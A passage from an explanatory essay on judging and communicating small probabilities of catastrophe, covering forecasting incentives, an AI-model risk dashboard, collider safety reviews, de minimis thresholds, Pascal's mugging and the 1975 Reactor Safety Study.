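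Someone who answers 0.1 percent can expect a score of

0.01 × 0.999² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.009981

Lower scores are better, so the honest answer scores better, but only by 0.000081. Answering 60 percent when the truth is 70 percent worsens the score by 0.01, more than 120 times as much. Forecasters with limited time therefore have an incentive to work on the everyday questions and guess at the rare ones, even though a tenfold error about a disaster could matter far more to the people who rely on the forecast.

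The logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, penalizes errors about rare events more heavily. Answering 0.1 percent when the true probability is 1 percent lowers the expected score about two thirds as much as answering 60 percent when it is 70 percent. A forecaster who answers zero for an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. Before the tournament, Karger and colleagues listed the choice of scoring rule and answer format among ten challenges for forecasting existential risks. They also recommended giving participants practice in judging probabilities below 1 percent.

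No scoring rule can give forecasters an incentive to report their true probability of human extinction, because nobody would be around to work out the scores if it happened. If humanity survives, a forecaster who answered 3 percent scores slightly worse than one who answered zero, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would always answer zero.

Prediction markets have a similar problem. A contract that pays one dollar if humanity goes extinct by 2100 is worthless to a buyer who wants the money, because the buyer will never collect. That suggests a price of zero, regardless of what traders believe about AI. But selling is unattractive too, because someone who sells the contract for 3 cents would normally have to set aside the other 97 cents until 2100 and would do much better with a savings account. A price of a few cents could therefore last for years without reflecting anyone's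 opinion.

At one time, the forecast on the most active question about human extinction on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was a 0.3 percent chance before 2100. A linked series of questions implied a 12 percent chance that the population would fall by more than 95 percent in the same period. Some of that gap is reasonable, since a collapse could leave hundreds of millions of people alive. Some of it may come from incentives, because the site rewards forecasters with points, which survivors could still award after a collapse but nobody could after extinction. The pooling method also mattered, since the site's own weighted forecast for the same series implied 3.7 percent instead of 12.

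The tournament's reciprocal scoring avoids this problem, but it can tempt participants to collude or settle on an easy guess. Karger and colleagues warned of both and proposed rules to discourage them.

Bets on smaller disasters can pay out, provided that people agree on what counts. The LessWrong post *probability of ai caused disaster* compares questions on Metaculus and on Manifold, another prediction site. One Manifold question asks whether an AI-related disaster will kill a million people or cause $1 trillion in damage before 2070. A reader pointed out that the sudden popularity of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had a roughly $1 trillion effect on the technology sector, and asked whether that counted. The reply was that the question's wording did not exclude it, but that its creator probably meant something AI caused more directly. Traders who agree about the future of AI could therefore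 bet differently because they read the question differently.

### A dashboard of AI forecasts

In September 2026, many people first heard that AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent. Axios reported that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had drawn more than 110 million views. Two days after that article, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes, including those caused by AI.

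The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts each week from four AI models and publishes the median, with equal weight for each model. It uses the eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, and takes only one from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

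The launch figures date from September 10, 2026. A catastrophe again means the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The table compares AIRO's forecasts with the answers experts on the institute's LEAP panel gave to similar questions in May and June.

| Event | By | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Same | 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Same | 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
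| Catastrophe from any cause | 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Same | 2100 | 19% | 10% |

AIRO's forecast of a catastrophe caused by AI in the twelve months after the launch was 0.01 percent. The dashboard also covers smaller harms, such as cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics, but their thresholds combine different kinds of damage. One threshold is either 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in losses. The institute warns that these are not forecasts of deaths alone, and a reader who missed the warning could easily be frightened by a figure that mostly reflects financial losses.

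Each model also forecast how the index would change over the following six months. When the models assumed faster AI progress than predicted, with an index score at the 75th percentile of their forecasts, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47 percent to about 0.67 percent.

The pooling rule makes less difference here than it does for human forecasters, because the models' forecasts are much closer together. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6 percent. Since the median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, the mean of all four is about 5.3 percent, and the geometric mean of odds is about 4.5 percent. Extremising with a power of 2.5 would cut the median to 0.1 percent, but this would be hard to justify unless the models had largely separate evidence.

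The choice of models matters more. If a model that agreed with Opus 5 had replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median for 2050 would have been between 3 and 3.75 percent. New models will join the dashboard as they overtake the old ones on the index, so the published risk could rise or fall by a large fraction in a week even if nothing else had changed. Readers can check for this because the institute also publishes each model's forecast separately.

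Agreement among the models is weak evidence that they are right. All four come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Kauk found similar agreement in a much larger group by putting the broader question from the 2023 expert survey to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the human researchers. Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent and suggests that they reflect what people have written, including published expert polls. In 18 percent of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. AIRO's models can also search the web, so they may find the human forecasts that readers then compare with the models' estimates.

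Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7 percent for the cheapest models to 13.2 percent for the most expensive. AIRO selects the most capable models, which might raise its figures. This could be an advantage if more capable models judge the danger more accurately, but Kauk's data cannot settle whether they do. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, and letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its answer.

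Wording also affects AI models' estimates. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested 15 model setups on everyday inferences, such as whether it has rained. Each model estimated the probability of a statement before and after receiving one new piece of information, which moved the estimates by 16 to 29 percentage points on average in the expected direction. In 13 of the setups, introducing the information with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one made answers at the ends of the scale less common in every setup. None of the questions concerned catastrophes, so the size of any effect on AIRO is unknown. Kauk used only one English prompt and suggests testing other wordings next.

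The institute is fairly cautious about AIRO. It calls automated forecasting a supplement to asking people, and describes the white paper's forecasts under different policies as preliminary. Its main evidence for trusting the models is that AI has matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, which it says gives "some basis" for thinking AI forecasting may now be the best available. But for AI, as for superforecasters, success on short-term questions is weak evidence about whether 0.47 percent should have been 0.05 or 5 percent.

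Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls for a new contest between people and AI, with regular updates, several time horizons and questions chosen by decision-makers. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The contest would still test forecasting skill more fairly than a comparison with one old set of human answers, because people could update their forecasts as the models do. It would produce useful results on short-term questions within months, but AIRO's forecast for 2050 couldn't be scored until that year.

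## When a probability is low enough to ignore

Suppose the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were exactly right, and AI has a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The first two premises of the argument from a low number then hold, and only the third is left: that a probability this low is safe to set aside, given what is at stake. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is

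0.0038 × 8,000,000,000 ≈ 30 million deaths

The expected death toll is an average over two very different outcomes, a 99.62 percent chance that AI does not wipe out humanity and a 0.38 percent chance that it kills almost everyone. Still, anyone who measures risks by expected deaths, as the Bureau of Reclamation does for dams, would have to treat this risk as very serious.

Whether to act on 30 million expected deaths also depends on what precautions cost and how well they work. A $30 billion safety program that removed a tenth of the risk would save about 3 million expected lives at roughly $10,000 each, which is cheap. If it removed only a millionth, it would save about 30 expected lives at $1 billion each, and the money would do far more good elsewhere. A program could also cause deaths, for example by delaying a medical treatment.

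A philosopher's blog post, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, argues for urgent research and precautions even if there is only a 1 percent chance that, within a decade, someone will develop a technology humanity might not survive. One reader replied that the chance is much lower, and that more safety work would be a poor investment even at 1 percent, because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist yet and many people are already trying. The second objection may be wrong, but it is a legitimate reason to do less, and it doesn't depend on treating 1 percent as negligible.

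### The collider and the strangelet

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. After *Scientific American* received a letter asking about black holes, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that RHIC could not credibly make one. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he added that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many strange quarks, which ordinary matter lacks. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes a surge of media inquiries. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report.

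People feared that a negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb atomic nuclei, growing until it consumed the Earth. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues listed four conditions for this in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, and theory gave reasons to doubt all four. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it must last long enough to do damage, the lumps must be negatively charged, and collisions between heavy nuclei must be able to make them.

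The physicists also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei, have been hitting the Moon's bare surface for billions of years. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that this had caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei, most of them at lower energies than RHIC's, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

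Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), three physicists at the European laboratory CERN, found a gap in this argument in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* Anything a cosmic ray creates on the Moon moves very fast and probably breaks up. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so they could create strangelets that are almost at rest and survive. The physicists therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in newly forming stars and eventually make them explode like supernovae. A typical galaxy has about five supernovae per thousand years. If strangelets increase that rate by at most half, a RHIC collision has less than one chance in 10¹⁹ of making a slow strangelet.

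At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, this put the yearly risk below two in a billion. Dar and colleagues concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". That does not follow, because if the risk were at their limit, RHIC would make an average of one dangerous strangelet in 500 million years, and the chance of at least one in that time would be 63 percent.

The Brookhaven report had a similar problem. Its first version used the Moon to derive several upper limits on the risk, depending on how strangelets might form, and described limits of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error" (Kent 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*).

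Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, later guessed at how this happened. If RHIC were certain to make a dangerous strangelet, then on the most cautious assumptions cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon, and the Moon could not plausibly have survived. Its survival looks very reassuring. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making one, cosmic rays would have made only about one on the Moon, on average, with a 37 percent chance of making none. The Moon's survival is therefore little evidence against a risk of that size.

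After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues tightened their limits about tenfold and removed the reassuring descriptions. In the revised report, they do not try to say what limit would be acceptable and rely on the physics instead. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, remarked that they had shifted their ground "considerably". Jaffe and colleagues also reported a flaw that others had found in the supernova argument. If strangelets last only a fraction of a second, those made in space would decay before reaching a star, while one made at RHIC might still have time to do harm.

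Kent multiplied the limits by the world population of the time, about six billion.

| Upper limit for ten years of RHIC | Probability | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues, main limit | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, revised, least cautious | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Same, intermediate | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Same, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

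These are upper limits, not estimates, and Kent stressed that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. But anyone who presents a limit as reassuring enough should be willing to go ahead even if the risk is exactly that high. Kent doubted that RHIC would have won approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula, who led the CERN panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

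To show how low a limit might have to be, Kent turned to British rules on nuclear waste, which do not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. The same expected loss spread over six billion people gives

0.000001 × 5 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

The main limit from Dar and colleagues is about two million times higher than Kent's standard of 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If future generations count too, and there could be 10¹⁷ future lives, the standard drops to 10⁻²² per year. Other regulators don't keep lowering the acceptable probability as the number of people at risk grows. The Bureau of Reclamation stops at one in a million, however many people live below the dam. So Kent's calculation shows that calling the RHIC limits adequate was inconsistent with some existing policy, but it doesn't establish 10⁻¹⁵ as the right standard.

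Kent also considered that the research might conceivably save many lives one day. That could justify the risk, but it would not make the risk negligible. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed an "asteroid test", under which a new risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that everyone now alive will probably die within 120 years, but that this would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year.

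### What the later review relied on

CERN had to answer similar fears about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The report on RHIC had ruled out black holes because gravity is far too weak at these energies, but theories with extra dimensions of space then made tiny black holes conceivable at the LHC. In 2003 a CERN group argued that such black holes would evaporate almost immediately through Hawking radiation, which physicists widely expect but have never observed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* criticizes this switch from one safety argument to another, but accepts that the switch doesn't make the collider dangerous.

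*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) also covers the possibility that black holes don't evaporate. If collisions could produce such black holes, cosmic rays would have been making them for billions of years. Charged ones would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, yet both survive. Neutral ones might have passed straight through, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them, and the black holes would have destroyed those stars long ago. Astronomers still observe many stars of both kinds. This argument accounts for the difference in speed that had weakened the Moon argument.

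For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues could use measurements from RHIC. Particles came out of its collisions as if from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, and they compared making a strangelet there to making an ice cube in a furnace. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot, with a lower density of the particles that strangelets need. The physicists also planned to check the furnace model against the LHC's first thousand or so heavy-ion collisions.

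The review gave no probability and did not need one, because it answered the most serious objections to each argument with further evidence. The reassurance about RHIC was probably right all along, since the theory was already strong and later data supported it. But the first public case for it included a poor argument, and Kent believed that the US government had approved the experiments partly on that basis. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still linked to the unrevised report. (RHIC's safe operation since then is weak evidence, because a machine with a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster would almost certainly have run safely too.)

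Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in it to join the debate. The American judge Richard Posner went further and proposed a federal board with the power to forbid research that posed an undue risk to human survival (quoted in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, 2008).

### Drawing a line

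The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon thought that people could ignore any probability below one in 10,000. As J.D. Hey and colleagues explain, he took this figure from mortality tables. It was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within the next day, which such men do not fear. Gibbon replied in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* that they are unafraid because they don't think about it. He asked whether a ticket holder would be "perfectly easy" if a lottery with 10,000 tickets were about to select someone for immediate death.

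According to a 1959 interview that Kent cites, Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, was ready to cancel the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe, such as igniting the atmosphere, was above three in a million. Calculations supposedly put the chance slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the project's analysis that could have produced such a figure. Hans Bethe, a physicist on the project, thought that Compton had made the figure up and that it was much too high.

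In regulation, a de minimis threshold is a probability below which officials treat a risk as zero. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, mention proposed thresholds from one in 10,000 to one in a trillion. The practical case for a threshold is that officials have limited time and money, and an agency that analyzed every conceivable hazard would never get to the serious ones. If tiny risks are also expensive to reduce, ignoring them gives about the same result as a full comparison of costs and benefits, with far less work. Some versions set the threshold for expected loss instead of probability, so an unlikely catastrophe still gets attention.

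### Pascal's mugging

A more theoretical argument for a threshold is that without one, a large enough promise or threat can outweigh everything else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, described this problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if refused. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue between a mugger and the mathematician Blaise Pascal. The mugger offers to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will do this, so the offer is worth 100 happy days on average. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day, so Pascal hands it over.

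*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, by the philosopher Bradley Monton, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces the idea to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714 to solve the St. Petersburg paradox. In one version of that game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the average prize (half of $2, a quarter of $4), so the average is infinite, yet few people would pay even $100 to play. If probabilities below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 are treated as zero, only the first 13 endings count, and the game is worth $13. Monton argues that people who always maximize expected value could needlessly, and with high probability, end up poor and close to death.

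Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* adds that evidence is usually too imprecise to determine the probability of a very unlikely outcome, and that this can be a good reason to round it to zero. Pascal, for example, could hardly have justified his estimate of one in 10 quadrillion over one a thousand times smaller.

None of this helps much with a risk of 0.38 percent, which is 38 trillion times as likely as the mugger's promise. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes how people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. An Effective Altruism Forum entry titled *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks to voting, which people consider reasonable although one vote is very unlikely to decide an election. The label fits better when a campaigner multiplies a tiny probability by all future lives. With the 10¹⁷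 future lives in Kent's calculation, even one chance in 10 quadrillion gives an expected loss of ten lives.

### Slicing a risk until it disappears

An exact threshold is arbitrary. Lundgren and Stefánsson repeat the question of why anyone should ignore a risk of one in a million but not a risk 0.001 percent larger. The objection is not decisive, because speed limits are arbitrary too, and a threshold can sort the clear cases even if it leaves borderline ones uncertain.

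A more serious problem is that ignored risks add up. Suppose a new chemical gives each exposed person a one-in-a-million chance of dying. In a town of 1,000 people, the expected loss is a thousandth of a death, and the council ignores it. If 300,000 such towns do the same, about 300 people die. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that a threshold would have to apply to the whole population over time, including the effects of future chemicals. But then officials would have to do the enormous analysis that the threshold was supposed to spare them.

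The same person can also divide a single risk into smaller ones. The table spreads the 0.38 percent chance of extinction evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100.

| Period | Chance of extinction from AI | Below 1 in 10,000? | Below 1 in a million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 78 years | 1 in 263 | No | No |
| A decade | 1 in 2,050 | No | No |
| A year | 1 in 20,500 | Yes | No |
| A week | 1 in 1.07 million | Yes | Yes |

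An official who applied Buffon's threshold to each year's risk would ignore it every year until 2100, and one who applied the stricter threshold to each week's risk would ignore it every week. Dividing the risk by cause has the same effect. If AI had 50 equally likely ways of causing extinction, each would have a chance of about 1 in 13,000 and fall below Buffon's threshold, even though the total risk would still be 1 in 263.

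A defender of thresholds can add up the probabilities of separate risks before applying the threshold, but must then decide whether to group together all the ways AI could cause extinction, all risks from new technologies, or everything that might happen this century. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities either still lets tiny chances of enormous prizes dominate decisions or produces circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

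Treating a small risk as exactly zero also makes people pass up precautions that have no downside. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine a committee choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one could, very rarely, cause cancer in a child with an unusual condition. If the committee ignored every risk below a strict threshold, it would have no reason to prefer the safer paint.

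Two other risk researchers, Aven and Seif, defended the principle as a useful way to handle risk in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren replied to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). The practical defense is reasonable for an agency deciding which hazards to analyze, if somebody occasionally checks the total risk from the hazards it ignores. It does little to justify ignoring a 0.38 percent chance of extinction, which is 38 times even Buffon's generous threshold. Someone who wants to ignore that chance would do better to argue that the available precautions cost too much or wouldn't work.

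### Fear and neglected probabilities

*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that people tend to make the opposite mistake when a danger arouses strong emotions, and overlook how unlikely it is. The evidence includes experiments involving electric shocks and arsenic, and public reactions to abandoned waste dumps, the pesticide Alar, and anthrax. After the September 11 attacks, many Americans refused to fly or bought gas masks. Such fear can itself do harm. Sunstein and Zeckhauser mention people who drive when flying would be safer, and children who miss Halloween because of extremely rare cases of razor blades in candy.

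In a February 2020 Bloomberg column, Sunstein (2020) applied the idea of probability neglect to the coronavirus. Using one city as an example, he wrote that its residents' risk of infection was probably "really low", much lower than their risk of flu or strep throat, and that telling them so would probably calm them. He urged officials to start by understanding the "potentially devastating consequences of probability neglect". A writer in the online magazine Merion West called such commentary "risk-illiterate nonsense". *Does the COVID-19 pandemic refute probability neglect?* (2020) argued that Sunstein was not justified in applying the concept to the pandemic.

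The column was probably right about most people's risk that week, but like the agencies' "low at this time", it said little about the following months. A risk that a healthy person might reasonably live with can also be too large for a government to reasonably ignore. If each of 330 million Americans has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, about 330,000 die, which is close to the recorded American death toll from Covid-19 by the end of 2020.

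Sunstein doesn't believe that a low probability always justifies doing nothing. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he argued that strong precautions can make sense when the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign reliable probabilities, as long as the precautions aren't too burdensome and don't create comparable dangers. That reasoning arguably fitted the situation in February 2020 better than his column did, since few tests were available and the virus was already spreading between countries.

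## How caveats are lost and small numbers are heard as safety

People reassured by a low probability estimate can overlook the conditions attached to it. Sunstein worries about the opposite mistake, in which frightened people overlook how unlikely a disaster is. Analysts usually state what they counted, what they assumed and how wrong they might be, but much of that can be lost before the number reaches the public.

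The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, estimated how likely American nuclear power plants were to have a major accident, and compared the likelihood of the deadliest accidents to that of meteor strikes. Just over three years later, the commission withdrew its support for the summary containing that comparison and called the overall estimate unreliable.

### A number to settle an argument

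In the 1950s and 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957 a laboratory working for the AEC estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion in damage. The AEC thought such an accident extremely unlikely but admitted that nobody knew the exact probability. An unpublished 1965 update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had become larger. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how opponents of nuclear power kept quoting the 1957 estimate and how the AEC's general manager hoped that a study of probabilities would "bury" it.

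Earlier attempts to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident had not gone well. One contractor, using the little operating data available, could show only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate, partly based on judgment, put the yearly chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. General Electric calculated that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when it needed to was less than one in 400 trillion, which Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called "nonsense".

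In March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan a better study. Hanauer wondered whether they dared attempt it before they knew how. Rasmussen warned that the result would be imprecise. The project went ahead anyway. It took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

The team used event trees and fault trees, like the engineers at the imaginary dam. They started from events such as a burst cooling pipe and estimated how likely the emergency systems were to fail, based on how often pumps and valves failed and how often maintenance workers and operators made mistakes, for which they had at least some data. They added up the probabilities of all the accident sequences that ended in melted fuel to get the chance of a core melt. They then estimated how many people would die, using 140,000 combinations of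 possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data.

The result surprised even Rasmussen. Many experts had assumed that the yearly chance of a core melt was about one in a million per reactor, but the final report put it at one in 20,000. It also found that small leaks, human error and single faults that disabled several systems at once were greater dangers than the huge burst pipe or ruptured reactor vessel that regulators had concentrated on.

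### What the meteor comparison left out

The public mostly heard about a different result. The table gives the study's estimates for the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980.

| Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| A reactor core melts | 1 in 200 |
| An accident kills at least 10 people soon afterwards | 1 in 30,000 |
| An accident kills at least 100 people soon afterwards | 1 in 100,000 |
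| An accident kills at least 1,000 people soon afterwards | 1 in 1 million |

The executive summary noted that the last figure matched the chance of a meteor hitting an American population center and killing 1,000 people. According to Wellock, the comparison with other risks came from James Ramey, an AEC commissioner who saw its value for public relations.

The comparison covered only deaths soon after an accident. For an accident with a yearly chance of one in a million per reactor, the team expected about 170 extra cancers a year among 10 million exposed people. Most would occur over a few decades, so the total might be around 5,000. With 100 reactors, the yearly chance of an accident at least that bad is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the chance of the meteor strike. The team left these cancers out because it had no comparable data on delayed deaths from fires or plane crashes. It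 also explained that 170 extra cancers would be hard to detect among the 17,000 that such a population would normally have each year, although the accident would still have caused them.

The summary also put the yearly chance that a reactor accident would kill any given person living near a plant at one in 5 billion. But a different table in the summary gave an expected two deaths a year among the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a reactor, or a chance of one in 7.5 million for each person. The one in 5 billion figure seems to count only prompt deaths, because it works out to 0.003 deaths a year among those 15 million people, roughly what the estimates of prompt deaths imply.

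The Reactor Safety Study included important caveats. It said its probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction. It made no judgment about whether the risks were acceptable, and said a broader part of society should decide that. A careful reader could find these caveats in the summary, along with the one in 200 chance of a core melt.

### "Relax, all is well"

By the time the final report came out in October 1975, Congress had split up the AEC and given its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In its press release, the commission said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and repeated the one in 5 billion figure. Its chairman called the study "soundly based and impressive".

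Supporters of nuclear power used the study in several political disputes. While some states and local governments were considering a moratorium on new plants, its main investigator defended the industry in an article titled *Nuclear power: safe by any measure*. The article cited several thousand reactor-years of operation as evidence of safety. By the rule of three, even 3,000 reactor-years without an accident would be consistent with a rate as high as one in 1,000 per reactor-year, so this record added little support to the study's much lower figures. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee overseeing nuclear policy, said people had also used the study to help pass the Price-Anderson law, which limited companies' liability for accidents.

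Udall objected to the study being presented as an assurance from a panel of scientists to "relax, all is well" on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television program broadcast in January 1979. The presenter, Jim Lehrer, lost a caveat in the program's own introduction when he told viewers that the study had found a serious nuclear accident about as likely as a meteor hitting a city. Most people would call a core melt a serious accident, and the study had estimated that one was 5,000 times as likely as that meteor strike.

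Other officials had warned about such misuse two years earlier. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Minutes of the ACRS Reactor Safety Study Working Group Meeting* (1977) include a statement in which William Rowe of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) praised the study as a considerable advance but urged the commission to control how its staff used the results and to document misuse by the public quickly. The EPA refused to give any credence to the final report's figure of one in 5 billion. The draft report had put the same risk at one in 300 million, and nobody had explained why the final figure was about 17 times lower. At the same meeting Saul Levine, who had run the study from day to day, emphasized that it was not presented as useful for policy decisions.

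### The review and the retreat

In March 1977 Udall asked the commission for a new summary because the existing one gave a misleading impression of certainty. The commission declined but set up a review panel of seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis. Its members included Rowe, earlier critics and defenders of the study, and people who had taken no side.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the fault-tree method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities in the study they reviewed were too high or too low, but they were sure that the stated margins of error were "greatly understated". The study had too little data in many places, and some of its statistical methods were wrong.

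One calculation estimated the probability that a single fault would stop several control rods from entering the reactor, so that it fails to shut down. The team took the geometric mean of an upper and a lower limit that were about a million times apart. If the limits were one in 1,000 and one in a billion, this method would give one in a million. The result depends as much on the lower limit as on the upper one. Lewis and colleagues, who considered the lower limit irrelevant to the real danger, called the practice "most deplorable".

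Some of the study's other choices overstated the danger of reactors. The team gave operators little credit for being able to improvise in an emergency, as they had during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Staff at what became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had thought the draft's accident probabilities were generally too high. Lewis and colleagues saw no way to weigh these errors against the ones that understated the danger. One panel member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give much confidence in a core melt probability well below the upper limit set by experience.

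The panel was harsher about the executive summary. It found the tone "soothing" and objected to comparing reactor accidents with drowning and air travel, which have quite different benefits and long-term effects. Lewis later told the commission that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and should never have been attached to the study.

The commission accepted these findings on January 18, 1979. Its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement that withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary. The commission no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. It ordered staff to send the panel's review to every known recipient of the study and attach it to any copy they gave out later.

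The commission did not withdraw the study itself and still expected staff to use parts of it where the data were good enough, for example to compare designs or rank accident sequences. It also supported wider use of the method in regulation. It did not conclude that reactors were more dangerous than the study had estimated. Lewis said on television that people were just "not as clear" about the safety of nuclear power as they had thought.

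Now the reassuring caveats went missing. On the same program Henry Kendall, a physicist and a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that the industry's claim that reactors were proven safe had "essentially been demolished", though he added that the reactors might not actually be unsafe. The Illinois Commission on Atomic Energy (1979) complained that the regulator's press release discredited the study in a single sentence on its first page, although the panel had also strongly praised the study. That criticism was partly fair, as the release did mention the praise, but only in half a sentence.

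Commission staff also checked how much the study had affected their own work. According to a survey circulated by Stephen Lewis (1979), a lawyer for the staff, it had played a substantive role in only a few licensing decisions, but most of the commission's letters about it had not properly explained the uncertainty. The staff member who reported the results wondered how far people had used the study to "improperly allay concerns". The letters may have spread more false confidence than the licensing decisions did, even though nobody would have treated the letters as decisions about safety.

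### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, ten weeks after the commission's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, and nobody is known to have died from it.

The accident is some evidence that the study's headline estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years was too low, though one accident can't show by how much. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years by the time of the panel's review. At the estimated rate, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 1.5 percent. At five times that rate, the top of the study's stated range, it was about 7 percent.

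The accident also showed that the study had been right about important things. The team had identified small coolant losses and operator error as major sources of risk, and had predicted that most core melts would kill nobody. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and regulation paid too little attention to small leaks and human error, even though the study had shown that they mattered. Nobody can know whether listening to them would have prevented the accident. But the reassuring total had attracted far more attention than the findings that could have made reactors safer.

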